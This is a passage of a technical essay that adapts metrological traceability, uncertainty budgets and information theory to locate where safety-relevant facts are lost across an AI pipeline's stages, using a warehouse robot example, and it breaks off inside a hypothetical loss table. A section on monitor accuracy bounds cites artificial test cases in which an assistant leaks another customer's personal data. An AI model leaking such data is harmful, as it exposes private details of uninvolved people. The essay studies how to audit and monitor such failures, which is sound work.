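# Tracing where safety-relevant information is lost across an AI system pipeline

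## Traceability, uncertainty budgets and the stages of an AI system

An AI system that acts in the world handles information in ordered stages, which together form its pipeline. Sensors record a scene, software turns the recording into numbers, a trained model chooses an action, and another program or a person checks the outcome. A fact that matters for safety can be lost at any stage, and a test score at the end shows only that something was lost, not where. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with a related problem. National laboratories pass units such as the kilogram to other laboratories, which pass them to industry. Each transfer adds some error, and whoever uses the last instrument needs to know how much. Metrologists use two tools for this. A traceability chain is a documented line of comparisons that leads back to a reference, and an uncertainty budget is a table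 of every source of doubt in a result, with its size and its share of the total. With some adjustment, both can be used to audit an AI pipeline.

### A person in the way

A robot that carries boxes around a warehouse might have a camera, an image encoder, a policy, an activity log and a monitor that reads the log. When a worker steps out from behind a rack, the fact to trace is that a person is in the way.

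The camera is the sensor, which records light as a grid of pixel values. If the worker stands in deep shadow or just outside the frame, those values are much the same as for an empty aisle, and no later stage of this pipeline can supply the missing information.

The encoder turns an image, a sound or a text into the internal numbers a model works with. Many encoders shrink the picture first. A distant worker who covered a few dozen pixels in the original may then cover two or three, and the encoder's output may be almost identical with and without that worker.

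The policy is the component that chooses what the system says or does. In the warehouse robot, it chooses a speed and direction for the wheels. When the policy is a language model, a component called the connector first translates the encoder's output into a form the model can read, but the warehouse robot has no connector. Even if the encoder's numbers clearly separate an occupied aisle from an empty one, the robot may still drive on because nothing in the policy's training tied that difference to braking.

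Suppose the robot brakes. The activity log, a running record of what the system does, then shows the time, the position and the words "slowed for obstacle". A pallet would have produced the same entry. The information that distinguishes this obstacle from a pallet passed through the camera, the encoder and the policy and had the right effect on the wheels, but it was lost in the log.

A monitor is a program, a model or a person that inspects a system's inputs, internal states, records or actions for danger. This robot's monitor can inspect only the log. Improving the monitor will not enable it to warn the warehouse staff when the robot comes close to people too often, because the log does not distinguish people from pallets.

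The hazard variable is the fact being traced. Here it is 1 if a person is in the robot's path and 0 if not. A stage loss is the drop in how well one can determine the hazard variable from a stage's output compared with its input. Quantifying that drop is a question for information theory.

Even a variable this simple needs a careful definition. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the guide to uncertainty from the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), illustrates this with a one-metre steel bar. Anyone measuring the bar to the nearest micrometre has to state the temperature and pressure at which the length holds, but this is unnecessary when measuring to the nearest millimetre. Similarly, a definition of "in the way" has to specify how far ahead of the robot the path extends, and whether a worker walking towards it or an arm reaching past a rack counts. Two auditors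 who use different definitions will get different losses from the same encoder, and the difference will appear to come from the encoder.

### Traceability and calibration

Engineers often use "traceability" to mean keeping records of things like which batch a part came from or which version of a dataset went into a model. The third edition of JCGM's international vocabulary defines *metrological traceability* more narrowly, as a property of a measurement result. A "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" must connect the result to a reference, and each calibration contributes to the result's uncertainty.

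Traceability is a property of a result, so an instrument or a laboratory is not traceable in itself. The chain must be unbroken because the error at a missing link could be of any size. It must also be documented, and Hall (2025), in *Modelling Metrological Traceability*, remarks that this is an odd requirement for a scientific definition. Hall explains that society uses traceability to make measurements reliable, which requires that someone other than the measurer be able to audit the steps.

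JCGM warns about the looser usage and recommends the full term wherever confusion is possible. The warning applies to AI, where a complete activity log or a full history of the training data gives traceability in the record-keeping sense. An auditor can use these records to learn where a number came from, but not how far off it may be.

Each link in the chain is a calibration, which JCGM describes as a two-step operation. The first step is to measure standards of known value with an instrument under stated conditions and record its indications, along with the uncertainties in both the standards' values and the indications. The second step is to use the relation between those values and indications to convert later indications into results.

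The known values come from reference standards, which are objects, datasets or procedures with an assigned value and an uncertainty, against which people compare others. Examples in JCGM's entry *measurement standard* include a one-kilogram mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms and a set of reference solutions of cortisol in human serum, each with a certified value. The set of solutions is the closer model for AI, where a labelled set of test scenes could serve the same purpose if each label came with an uncertainty.

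Metrologists distinguish error from uncertainty. Error is the difference between a result and the true value, which nobody can know exactly. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes uncertainty as the "doubt about the true value" that remains after measurement. A standard uncertainty expresses this doubt as a standard deviation. Type A evaluation estimates it using statistics on a series of readings, while Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate or a physical argument.

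### A budget for a balance

To get from the separate links to one figure for the final result, metrologists use the law of propagation of uncertainty. Write the result y as a function f of N inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. If the inputs are independent, JCGM gives the combined variance as

u²(y) = (∂f/∂x₁)² u²(x₁) + (∂f/∂x₂)² u²(x₂) + … + (∂f/∂x_N)² u²(x_N)

where u(x₁) is the standard uncertainty of the first input, and so on. Each derivative is a sensitivity coefficient, the amount by which the result moves per small unit of change in that input. One can calculate it from f, or find it by experiment, changing one input while holding the others still. The experimental route matters for systems whose f nobody can write down. Where f only adds and subtracts its inputs, every coefficient is +1 or −1 and the variances simply add.

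Hall's worked example is a balance with a fixed offset. Each reading equals the true mass, plus the offset, plus a random error that varies between readings. Weighing a standard mass and subtracting its certified value from the reading gives the offset. If the certificate gives 100.0000 g and the balance shows 100.0012 g, the offset is 1.2 mg, and a later reading of 80.0052 g for another object is corrected to 80.0040 g.

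Now follow the errors. Let S be the unknown amount by which the certificate overstates the standard, C the random error of the calibration reading, and R the random error of the later reading. Substituting one step into the other, as Hall does, leads to

result − true mass = S − C + R

Calibration passes on the full error in the standard. If the certificate overstates the standard by 0.05 mg, the calibration makes the offset 0.05 mg too small, and every object then comes out 0.05 mg too heavy. Careful use of the balance cannot reveal this error; someone has to compare the standard with a better one. The certified value itself came from weighing against another standard, so S contains a similar sum, and this continues up to a primary standard.

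Suppose the three standard uncertainties are 0.05 mg for the mass standard, 0.10 mg for repeatability during calibration and 0.10 mg for repeatability in use. The budget is then:

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass standard | Type B, from the certificate | 0.05 mg | 0.0025 mg² | about 11% |
| Repeatability during calibration | Type A, from repeated readings | 0.10 mg | 0.0100 mg² | about 44% |
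| Repeatability in use | Type A, from repeated readings | 0.10 mg | 0.0100 mg² | about 44% |
| Combined | square root of the summed variances | 0.15 mg | 0.0225 mg² | 100% |

The last column shows which improvements would reduce the total uncertainty most. A standard with half the uncertainty would cost more and bring the total down only from 0.15 mg to 0.144 mg. Averaging four readings instead of one, both in calibration and in use, would bring it down to about 0.087 mg and take only a few extra minutes. JCGM advises that the effort put into an input's traceability should match that input's contribution to the result. Likewise, in an AI audit, relabelling a test set with great care is wasted effort if most of the uncertainty about a stage's loss comes from testing on only fifty scenes.

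A loss budget is the corresponding table for a pipeline, listing each stage's loss and the uncertainty of that figure. The balance's budget lists sources of uncertainty in a single number, whereas each stage loss is a separate finding with its own uncertainty. An encoder's loss may therefore be large even when an auditor knows it very precisely.

Doubling the 0.15 mg uncertainty gives an interval of ±0.30 mg, which covers the true mass about 95% of the time if the errors are roughly normal. That is ample for a kitchen but too wide for someone who needs to know the mass to a tenth of a milligram. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, stresses in its traceability policy that traceability alone does not guarantee fitness for purpose, since the uncertainty must also be small enough for the need at hand. Under the policy, whoever provides a result must support the claim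 that it is traceable, and whoever uses the result must assess that claim. In the warehouse, the monitor's supplier would have to present the chain of calibrations and the operator would have to assess it. Even if the monitor's miss rate is fully traceable, a rate of one person in five may be too high for safe use.

### Errors that results share

Simply adding the variances is valid only when the inputs are independent. JCGM warns that unjustified shortcuts, such as ignoring a dependency between inputs, can be as damaging as omitting a source of uncertainty, and can even break the traceability chain.

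Dependencies arise wherever two results rely on the same calibration. If we calibrate the balance once and then weigh objects A and B in turn, both results contain the same S and C, and with the figures above the correlation between their errors is about 0.56. In the difference between the two masses, S and C cancel, as Hall shows, leaving only the two reading errors and an uncertainty of 0.14 mg. Treating the weighings as independent would give 0.21 mg. In the total of the two masses, the shared errors double, so the correct uncertainty is 0.26 mg, but assuming independence would again give 0.21 mg.

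The gap can be much wider. JCGM describes ten 1,000-ohm resistors wired in series, each calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so their combined uncertainty is 1 ohm. Treating the ten values as independent would give 0.32 ohm.

Hall cautions that the difference between two masses seems to need no standard in the balance example only because the model is simple. The balance has an offset, which cancels, and no other fault. If it also had a gain error, which scales every reading by the same factor, the difference would depend on the standards again.

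A stage loss is a difference between two scores, and an auditor will often take both scores on the same labelled scenes. Random errors in those labels make any stage loss look smaller than it is. Suppose 5% of the labels for a binary hazard variable are wrong, at random. If the variable can be read correctly from one stage in 95% of scenes and from the next in 75%, the two stages will score 90.5% and 72.5% against those labels. The real drop is 20 points, but the measured drop is 18. The label errors act partly as an offset, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and partly as a gain of less than one, which shrinks the difference.

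The law of propagation is also limited because it treats f as a straight line over the range of the errors. Where f curves strongly, the guide adds higher-order terms, and *JCGM Publications*, a list kept by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), now includes a 2026 amendment on nonlinear models. The main alternative is simulation, which means drawing the inputs at random many times, running each draw through the model and looking at the spread of the outputs. Simulation is probably the safer choice when f contains a neural network.

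### The calibration chain and the signal chain

The signal chain and the calibration chain are easy to confuse. The signal chain runs from the scene, through the camera, the encoder, the policy and the log, to the monitor's verdict. Metrologists call such a chain within a single measuring system a measuring chain; an example in JCGM's entry *measuring chain* is a microphone, an attenuator, a filter, an amplifier and a voltmeter in a row. The calibration chain runs from a standard, through successive comparisons, to one instrument. It carries a known relation between readings and true values, along with any error left by the earlier comparisons, but no information about the worker in the aisle.

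The elements of a conventional measuring chain behave in known ways. JCGM defines a measuring transducer, such as a thermocouple, as a device whose output has a specified relation to its input. An image encoder's output has no specified relation to the presence of a person. Any relation comes from training, and an auditor has to establish it by experiment.

For this reason each stage of the signal chain needs a calibration chain of its own. A calibrated camera supports claims about pixel values. It supports no claim about whether the encoder's output still separates an occupied aisle from an empty one. For the warehouse robot the requirements would look roughly like this, leaving aside how many such references anyone has built:

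| Stage | Reading to calibrate | What the reference must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Pixel values | Targets whose brightness and position someone has measured without the camera |
| Encoder | An estimate of the hazard variable, extracted from the internal numbers | Staged scenes in which a laser survey, say, has established whether a person was in the path |
| Policy | Brake or drive on | The correct action for each staged scene, settled beforehand |
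| Activity log | The entry for each event | An independent recording of what the robot did and what it met |
| Monitor | Alarm or no alarm | Logs from runs with a known number of close encounters |

These chains can share a reference higher up. If one laser survey supplies the truth for the encoder, the policy and the log, a mistake in the survey affects all three, as S does, and the auditor has the same problem as with the ten resistors. JCGM also requires anyone who specifies a reference to include when it was used in setting up the chain. This date is especially important for an encoder that changes with a software update, because a calibration from before the update describes a different instrument.

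A more fundamental difficulty than bookkeeping is that the vocabulary defines traceability for measured quantities, while whether a person is in the way is a yes-or-no property. Metrologists call this a nominal property, like a blood group. The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), adds a chapter on such properties, with parallel terms including examination standard, examination calibration, examination uncertainty and examination traceability. The draft was out for a vote from April to July 2026, and BIPM still lists the third edition. The committee has also begun to look at AI. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a November 2025 workshop on AI and measurement uncertainty, whose takeaways included the need for terms that both fields recognise and the relevance of uncertainty to classification by AI.

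The balance's arithmetic therefore has to change, because an error in reading a yes-or-no fact is not an amount such as 0.15 mg. The reading can miss a person who is there or report one who is not, so auditors have to express both the losses and their uncertainty in terms of those two errors, or in bits.

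## What theory says can be lost at a stage

Information theory measures losses in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Here, the hazard variable Y is whether a person is in the warehouse robot's path, and its entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone has looked. H(Y) is 1 bit if someone is in the path half the time, but only 0.08 bits if someone is there 1% of the time, because "clear" is then nearly always the right guess.

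Let Z be a stage's output, and H(Y|Z) the average uncertainty about Y that remains after reading Z. The mutual information between the two is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

A stage loss in bits is the mutual information between Y and the stage's input, minus the mutual information between Y and its output.

### Processing adds no information

Suppose a stage produces its output B from its input A alone, perhaps with some random noise of its own. Anyone who already has A then learns nothing more about Y from B. This is the Markov condition, and under it the data-processing inequality holds:

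I(Y; B) ≤ I(Y; A)

The proof in Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, rests on the chain rule, which splits the information in a pair of signals into what the first carries and what the second adds. Taking A and B in both orders gives

I(Y; A) + I(Y; B|A) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A|B)

The Markov condition makes the second term zero, so the loss, I(Y; A) − I(Y; B), equals I(Y; A|B), which is never negative. This is how much more someone who has read the output could learn about the hazard by also reading the input.

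A stage can discard most of its input without losing any safety-relevant information. Tulsiani gives the example of tossing a coin with an unknown bias, where the number of heads contains as much information about the bias as the full sequence of tosses. Similarly, a log that replaces a thousand camera frames with one number could in principle preserve all the information the frames contain about the hazard variable.

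The inequality also applies inside a single network. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies it to information about which features belong to which object. In a deterministic model, no layer can hold more of this information than the layer before it. For example, a scene with a walking person beside a parked forklift has much the same features as one with a standing person beside a moving forklift, and only this information distinguishes them.

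For a chain of n stages, let Z₀ be the input to the first stage and Z₁ to Zₙ the successive outputs. When we add up the losses, the intermediate terms cancel:

[I(Y; Z₀) − I(Y; Z₁)] + … + [I(Y; Zₙ₋₁) − I(Y; Zₙ)] = I(Y; Z₀) − I(Y; Zₙ)

The terms would cancel for any score. The Markov condition also guarantees that no entry is negative, so a gain at one stage cannot mask a loss at another.

A result in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) gives another reason to count in bits. The drop in entropy is the only measure of loss, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three conditions: the losses of successive deterministic steps add up, a step chosen by a weighted coin loses the weighted average of the two options' losses, and a slight change to a step changes its loss only slightly. But the drop in entropy counts every distinction a step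 discards, including irrelevant ones such as the colour of the racks, and it doesn't measure the information lost to noise. A stage that flips a fair binary signal at random leaves its entropy at one bit while destroying information about Y. The right quantity for an audit is therefore the drop in mutual information with the hazard variable.

### The same fault costs less the second time

Suppose a person is in the path half the time, and a row of identical stages passes along a yes or no for whether someone is there. Each stage flips the answer 10% of the time. After two stages, the answer is wrong if exactly one of them flipped it, which happens 18% of the time. If both flip it, the second flip undoes the first.

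| After stage | Signal wrong | Information left | Loss at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.320 bits | 0.211 bits |
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.198 bits | 0.122 bits |

The first stage loses more than twice as much information as the second, even though both have the same fault. A loss budget in bits therefore shows where information disappeared in this pipeline, but not which component is worse.

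The budget also doesn't show which stage is most worth repairing. In the two-stage version, it lists losses of 0.469 bits at the first stage and 0.211 bits at the second, but making either stage perfect would raise the information at the end by the same 0.211 bits, from 0.320 to 0.531. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the stage with the largest loss is the best place to start improving, as the largest entry was in the balance's uncertainty budget.

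Measuring loss by total variation distance instead gives identical stages the same score. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys how noisy stages shrink such distances. A stage that flips a binary signal with probability δ multiplies the distance between the "person" and "no person" distributions by 1 − 2δ, wherever the stage sits. With δ = 0.1, as here, one stage leaves 0.8 of the distance, two leave 0.64 and three leave 0.512. If the miss and false alarm rates differ, the multiplier is the absolute value of one minus their sum. The fraction of mutual information that survives a flipping stage is not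 fixed in this way, but it is at most (1 − 2δ)², or 64%.

The multiplier is worth listing beside the bits, particularly because the bits also depend on how common the hazard is. The first flipping stage loses 47% of the available information when a person is in the path half the time and 69% when a person is there 1% of the time, but the multiplier is 0.8 in both cases. A loss in bits means little unless the auditor also states what share of scenes are hazardous.

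### Side paths, memory and monitors that read several stages

Real pipelines often violate the Markov condition. Suppose the robot's log saves space by recording only whether the path's status has changed since the previous entry, and a person is on the path half the time, independently from one entry to the next. A reader with only the latest entry or only the previous status can't tell anything about whether someone is there now, but a reader with both knows for certain. This is the exclusive-or pattern, which Tulsiani uses to show that two signals can each carry zero bits about a third variable but together carry one bit.

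An auditor who looked only at the latest log entry would record a loss of one bit at the log. If the monitor remembers the previous status, the auditor would then record a gain of one bit at the next stage. Both figures would be misleading, although the total would be correct.

Side paths cause a similar problem. For example, the monitor at the end of the two flipping stages might also read a second sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the main path. The main path delivers 0.320 bits and the sensor 0.531, but together they deliver 0.653 bits rather than 0.851, because some of their information is the same. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the total between them, since each one's share depends on which is counted first. Two sensors with independent 10% error rates carry 0.531 bits each and 0.742 together, so under the chain rule the one counted first gets 0.531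 and the other gets 0.211.

The auditor can fix this by redrawing the stage boundaries so that each stage's output is everything any later component can still read, including stored states and signals that bypass the next stage. In many neural networks, this includes signals carried by connections that skip layers. Redrawing the boundaries restores the Markov condition and the non-negative losses, but it makes the stages larger and less tidy.

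For a network of paths, Polyanskiy and Wu give a bound that an auditor can calculate before measuring anything end to end. The bound treats each component as surviving at random, with a probability equal to the largest share of information it can pass on (0.64 for a 10% flip). The share of information that gets through the network is at most the probability that at least one route from source to monitor survives. This limit is 0.41 for the two stages in a row, where the actual share is 0.320, and 0.79 with the extra sensor, where the actual share is 0.653.

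### Information that a given decoder can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a message. An encrypted message therefore carries as much information as the plain text, since such a reader could break the code. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for the reader's computational limits.

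The auditor first fixes a family V of permitted decoders, each of which turns a signal into a probability for every value of Y. The uncertainty left after reading Z is then the lowest average penalty that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y|Z) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[Z](Y)

where f[Z](Y) is the probability that decoder f gave to the value that turned out to be true. Usable information is the improvement over the best guess without Z:

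I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

V must allow its decoders to ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise as data pass through a stage. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting the encrypted message leaves mutual information unchanged but raises the information a language-processing program can use from about zero. The same can happen with the space-saving log. If a linear decoder, which can only weight its inputs and add them up, receives both the change entry and the previous status, no weighted sum separates "occupied" from "clear", so usable information is zero. A stage that works out the current status from the two raises usable information to one bit, while mutual information stays at one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational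 Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same possibility in learned representations, where a fact stored in a highly nonlinear form can be fully present but barely usable.

A result in van Rooyen's *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) helps explain when this can happen. Van Rooyen states the data-processing inequality in terms of the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve, and shows that it still holds when the decision rules are restricted, provided that running the stage and then an allowed rule counts as an allowed rule on the original input. Fairness constraints on the final decisions automatically meet this condition. Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work, but they can fail the condition. For example, a linear decoder placed after a stage that combines its inputs nonlinearly is not a linear decoder of those inputs. If the stage is linear, the condition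 holds and linearly usable information cannot increase.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure the structure that a computationally limited observer can learn from data, without specifying a task. They aim to guide the choice of training data. An audit starts from a specific hazard variable, so the 2020 measure fits it better.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, provided the decoder family is not too rich, and they list serious faults in the common estimators of mutual information for complex signals. Some of those faults matter less for a yes-or-no hazard, which holds at most one bit. The harder problem in estimating mutual information for such a hazard is that no finite search covers every possible decoder. The guarantee for usable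 information is loose, however. With decoders whose probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, and 10,000 test scenes, one of its two error terms alone is 0.36 bits at 95% confidence, more than the entire loss at the second flipping stage. An auditor would probably rely on repeated resampling of the test scenes instead.

Of the two measures, usable information is the sensible default for an audit to report on learned stages such as encoders and policies. The audit should name the decoder family and use the same one on both sides of the stage. The family should resemble whatever reads the signal in operation. A negative loss is then a legitimate finding and means the stage made the hazard easier to read.

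Mutual information is the right measure of whether any later component, however good, could recover the fact, which matters when deciding whether to replace a camera or redesign a log. As long as V includes every constant guess, usable information about a yes-or-no hazard cannot exceed mutual information, so a high reading proves that the fact is present, but a low reading doesn't prove that it is absent. A drop in usable information across a stage therefore doesn't prove that the stage destroyed any information. But if a stage has a small set of possible outputs, like a log with forty standard phrases, the auditor can estimate the mutual information between output and hazard by counting how often each output occurs with and without the hazard. Subtracting this estimate from the usable information in the stage's input gives a minimum for the information the stage destroyed, apart from sampling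 error.

### The best a monitor can do

Auditors usually score a monitor's verdicts by balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on hazardous cases and its accuracy on safe ones. Xin Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical bound to find an upper limit on this score.

Let P₀ be the distribution of records that the monitor reads in safe cases and P₁ the distribution in hazardous cases. Call A the set of records it approves. Its balanced accuracy is

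½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The difference in the last bracket cannot exceed the total variation distance TV between P₀ and P₁, by the definition of that distance. It follows that

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

A monitor reaches the limit if it approves a record exactly when that record is more probable in safe cases than in hazardous ones. Choosing at random between fixed monitors doesn't help, because the resulting score is the average of their scores.

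Suppose the entry "slowed for obstacle" appears in 90% of the runs in which the robot meets a person and in 60% of the other runs, because the robot also slows for pallets. TV is then 0.3, and a monitor that reads only this entry cannot score above 65%. For the flipping stages, the limits are 90%, 82% and 75.6%. The bound does not depend on how common the hazard is, which makes stages easier to compare but can make a monitor look better than it is. If the hazard occurs in 1% of cases, a monitor that misses 10% of hazards and raises an alarm in 10% of the other cases produces eleven false alarms for every correct one.

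Xin Xu then divides a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts. The division needs a class of monitors to compare with, for instance all those that use only general knowledge about what log entries look like. Let TV_c be the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) that any monitor in the class can achieve. For a monitor in that class,

1 − balanced accuracy = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − TV_c) + (½ + ½ TV_c − balanced accuracy)

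The first term is irreducible given what the monitor reads. The second is the accuracy lost because the class lacks knowledge, and the third, utilisation, is the accuracy lost because this monitor doesn't fully use the knowledge available to it. With TV at 0.8, TV_c at 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 65%, the shortfall of 35 points consists of 10 irreducible points, 15 from missing knowledge and 10 from utilisation. Engineers can reduce the first term only by giving the monitor a different record to read. They can reduce the second by supplying a reference, such as a list of valid entries, and the third by using a better procedure or a better monitor.

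Two artificial data leaks from Xin Xu's study show the difference between the last two terms. In both, an assistant states a personal detail that belongs to another customer, and TV is 1. In the first, the leaked value is of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. Anyone who knows what an address looks like can spot it, so a monitor that misses it has a utilisation problem. Nine language models in the study had this problem to varying degrees. In the second, the leaked value is an ordinary one that the experimenter designated in advance. No monitor can beat 50% without the experimenter's key, so the whole shortfall is due to missing knowledge.

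The split depends on which class of monitors the auditor chooses. If the class includes every possible monitor, the knowledge term falls to zero and the utilisation term grows by the same amount. TV is rarely known outside constructed tests. Sampling error aside, an auditor who estimates it from the best available classifier will tend to underestimate it, and so call too much of the shortfall irreducible.

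Some hazards are differences between two runs, such as an answer that would have changed if another customer's data had been different. The record of a single run can then look the same in safe and hazardous cases. When it does, TV is 0 and no monitor can do better than 50%. Rerunning the system with the other customer's data changed lets the monitor compare the two answers. If the system's answers also vary at random, the number of reruns needed to detect a difference of size ε grows as 1/ε².

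### What a stage merges

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, examines the noise-free case, where a component either separates two inputs or does not. Each component defines a partition of all possible inputs into cells, and two inputs are in the same cell if the component does not separate them.

Anything computed from a component's percepts is the same for every input in a cell, so a stage can merge cells but never split them. If the log has the same entry for a person and a pallet, everything that depends on the log alone treats the two alike. One such pair, with different hazard values and the same output, proves that a stage has merged cases that matter. An audit also needs bits or error rates, because a single pair doesn't show how often those cases occur.

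Finding a merged pair can be difficult because nobody can test every input, and Mahran does not estimate how many tests a search would take. A component that guesses may also get both members of a merged pair right by luck. The chance of this is at most one in four, and it falls below one in a thousand if the auditor tests each member five times and the guesses are independent.

By the same reasoning, several monitors together separate two cases if at least one of them does, so a new monitor adds a distinction only if it separates some pair that all the others merge. In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge who reads only the answer sorts the twenty possibilities into ten cells. A second judge with the same rubric adds no distinctions. A judge who reads only the reasoning sorts the possibilities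 into just two cells, but together with the first judge can separate all twenty. For a safety audit, only pairs of one hazardous case and one safe case matter, so a monitor that only distinguishes red racks from blue ones adds no protection.

Noise weakens the claim that duplicate sensors are useless. A second sensor with the same 10% error rate as the first and independent errors draws no new distinction, but it raises the information from 0.531 to 0.742 bits. The best balanced accuracy stays at 90%, because there is no way to tell which sensor is right when the two disagree. Adding a third such sensor and taking a majority vote raises it to 97.2%. Mahran restricts the theory to exact partitions and leaves open how far it extends to pairs that a component can almost tell apart.

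The theory also limits what a probe can show. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from another model's internal states. If its output differs between two inputs, the internal states must differ too, but matching outputs don't show that the states match, because the probe may give the same output for different states. Even a distinction that the states preserve may not affect what the system does, as with the robot whose encoder registers the worker but whose policy keeps it driving.

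### Why one score cannot locate the fault

A pipeline's end-to-end score may depend continuously on the quality of each stage, measured from 0 to 1. Guo (2026) proves in *The Deterministic Horizon* that with two or more stages, no such score can identify the individual qualities. This can be seen with two stages, where the possible pairs of qualities fill a square. Any two points in the square with different scores can be joined by two routes that meet only at their ends. Along each route the score passes through every value in between, so each of those values comes from at least two different pairs of qualities.

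If the score of a pipeline of flipping stages is the product of the stages' multipliers, then qualities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45 in either order, even though one pipeline needs a new second stage and the other a new first stage. For scores that never fall when a stage improves, Guo finds that the number of distinguishable diagnoses consistent with one score grows at least in proportion to (1/δ)^(k−1), where k is the number of stages and δ is the precision used to describe each stage. For five stages described to the nearest tenth, that is on the order of ten thousand.

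Guo measured systems that look up documents and then have a language model write an answer from them. One widely used score, meant to check whether the answer is faithful to the documents, averaged 0.88 with good retrieval and a strong model. It fell to 0.71 when worse documents replaced the best ones and to 0.74 when a weaker model wrote the answer, so someone who saw only the score could not tell which stage had caused the drop. In a small experiment, 3 of 11 practitioners given such scores correctly located two planted faults, compared with 9 of 11 given separate scores for each stage. The difference is large and in the expected direction, but the groups are too small to establish the size of the effect.

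None of this makes a single score useless. As Guo notes, it may be perfectly adequate for deciding whether to deploy a system.

Guo also claims that k metrics are both necessary and sufficient for k stages. They are necessary, since fewer continuous metrics can't distinguish all combinations of qualities, but they are sufficient only locally. Guo requires the metrics to have independent gradients almost everywhere, meaning that a small change in the stages' qualities nearly always changes at least one metric. The proof then shows that nearby combinations get different scores, but distant combinations may get the same ones. For example, the mean and product of two qualities have independent gradients except where the qualities are equal, yet (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) both have a mean of 0.7 and a product of 0.45. If every metric treats the stages interchangeably, no number of metrics can identify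 which stage has which quality. One metric per stage is sufficient if each metric rises with its own stage's quality and doesn't depend on the others.

Some questions of cause remain open even with separate metrics. Guo derives a minimum error for any method that traces claims back to the documents they came from in pipelines that alternate retrieval and writing. If the model has a 10% chance at each stage of answering from memory and attaching a source afterwards, the minimum error for five stages is 41%. This is a worst case over specially constructed pipelines, and tracing may be much more accurate in ordinary ones.

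An auditor who can alter the pipeline can find the weak stage with only one kind of score. In the example with a score of 0.45, the auditor would replace the first stage with a perfect one and measure again. If the score rises to 0.5, the second stage was weak, and if it rises to 0.9, the first was. This is consistent with the theorem because each replacement in effect creates a new metric. However, the method requires a substitute whose quality the auditor already knows.

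## A stagewise audit and its loss budget

An audit that scores every stage and records the uncertainty in each score has eight steps. The auditor defines the hazard variable and the operating conditions, draws the signal chain, chooses a reference for each stage, and records every stage on the same test cases. The auditor then looks for the best way to read the hazard variable at each point, computes the losses and their uncertainties, applies a decision rule, and repeats the work after any change to the system.

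### Preparing the test

For the warehouse robot, the hazard variable might be 1 when any part of a person is within three metres of the robot's front and inside a strip that extends half a metre beyond each side of the robot. The operating conditions, such as lighting, driving speed, floor type, workers' clothing and software versions, define the range over which the results will apply. For example, a loss measured under bright lamps can't be used to support a claim about a dim night shift.

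The signal chain diagram has to include side channels, such as a bumper switch wired straight to the motors, earlier frames kept in the policy's memory, or positions that other robots send by radio. Leaving one out can produce misleading losses, as it did with the space-saving log. Test scenes can also contain unwanted channels. If the test team marks the floor with tape wherever a volunteer is about to step out, a decoder may learn to detect the tape.

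Each stage then needs a reference that does not depend on the component under test. Labels made from the robot's own camera images cannot reveal what the camera missed. A laser survey of the aisle can, but it also has errors, and the auditor needs to estimate how often they occur.

For each test case, the auditor saves the camera frame, the encoder's output, the policy's internal state, the log entry and the monitor's verdict from the same run, under one case number. If the policy makes random choices, a second run may put it in a different state, so readings from separate runs can't be combined into one case. The auditor also has to decide in advance how to match log entries to frames, since one entry may cover several seconds.

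Each case should be a separate encounter. Eight hundred frames from forty encounters are closer to forty cases than to eight hundred, because an encoder that misses a worker in one frame will usually miss the same worker in the next.

Finally, the auditor trains several decoders for each point in the chain and picks the best one, using cases outside the test set for both steps. Picking the best decoder on the test cases would overstate its accuracy. For example, if ten decoders each had a true balanced accuracy of 0.95 and independent errors, the best of them on 800 test cases would score about 0.012 too high on average. Some points need very little decoding, because the log uses forty standard phrases and the monitor's verdict is already a yes or a no.

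### An invented budget for the warehouse robot

The following figures are hypothetical. An auditor stages 800 encounters, 400 hazardous and 400 safe, and finds the best balanced accuracy at each point in the pipeline. The scene scores 1.00 by definition because the reference labels describe it. The conversion from scores to bits assumes that each reading is wrong equally often in hazardous and safe cases. A reading that is wrong with probability e then carries 1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

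| Stage | Wrong readings of its output | Best balanced accuracy | Loss in accuracy (share) | Loss in bits (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0 | 1.00 | | |
| Sensor | 16 | 0.98 | 0.02 (7%) | 0.141 (16%) |
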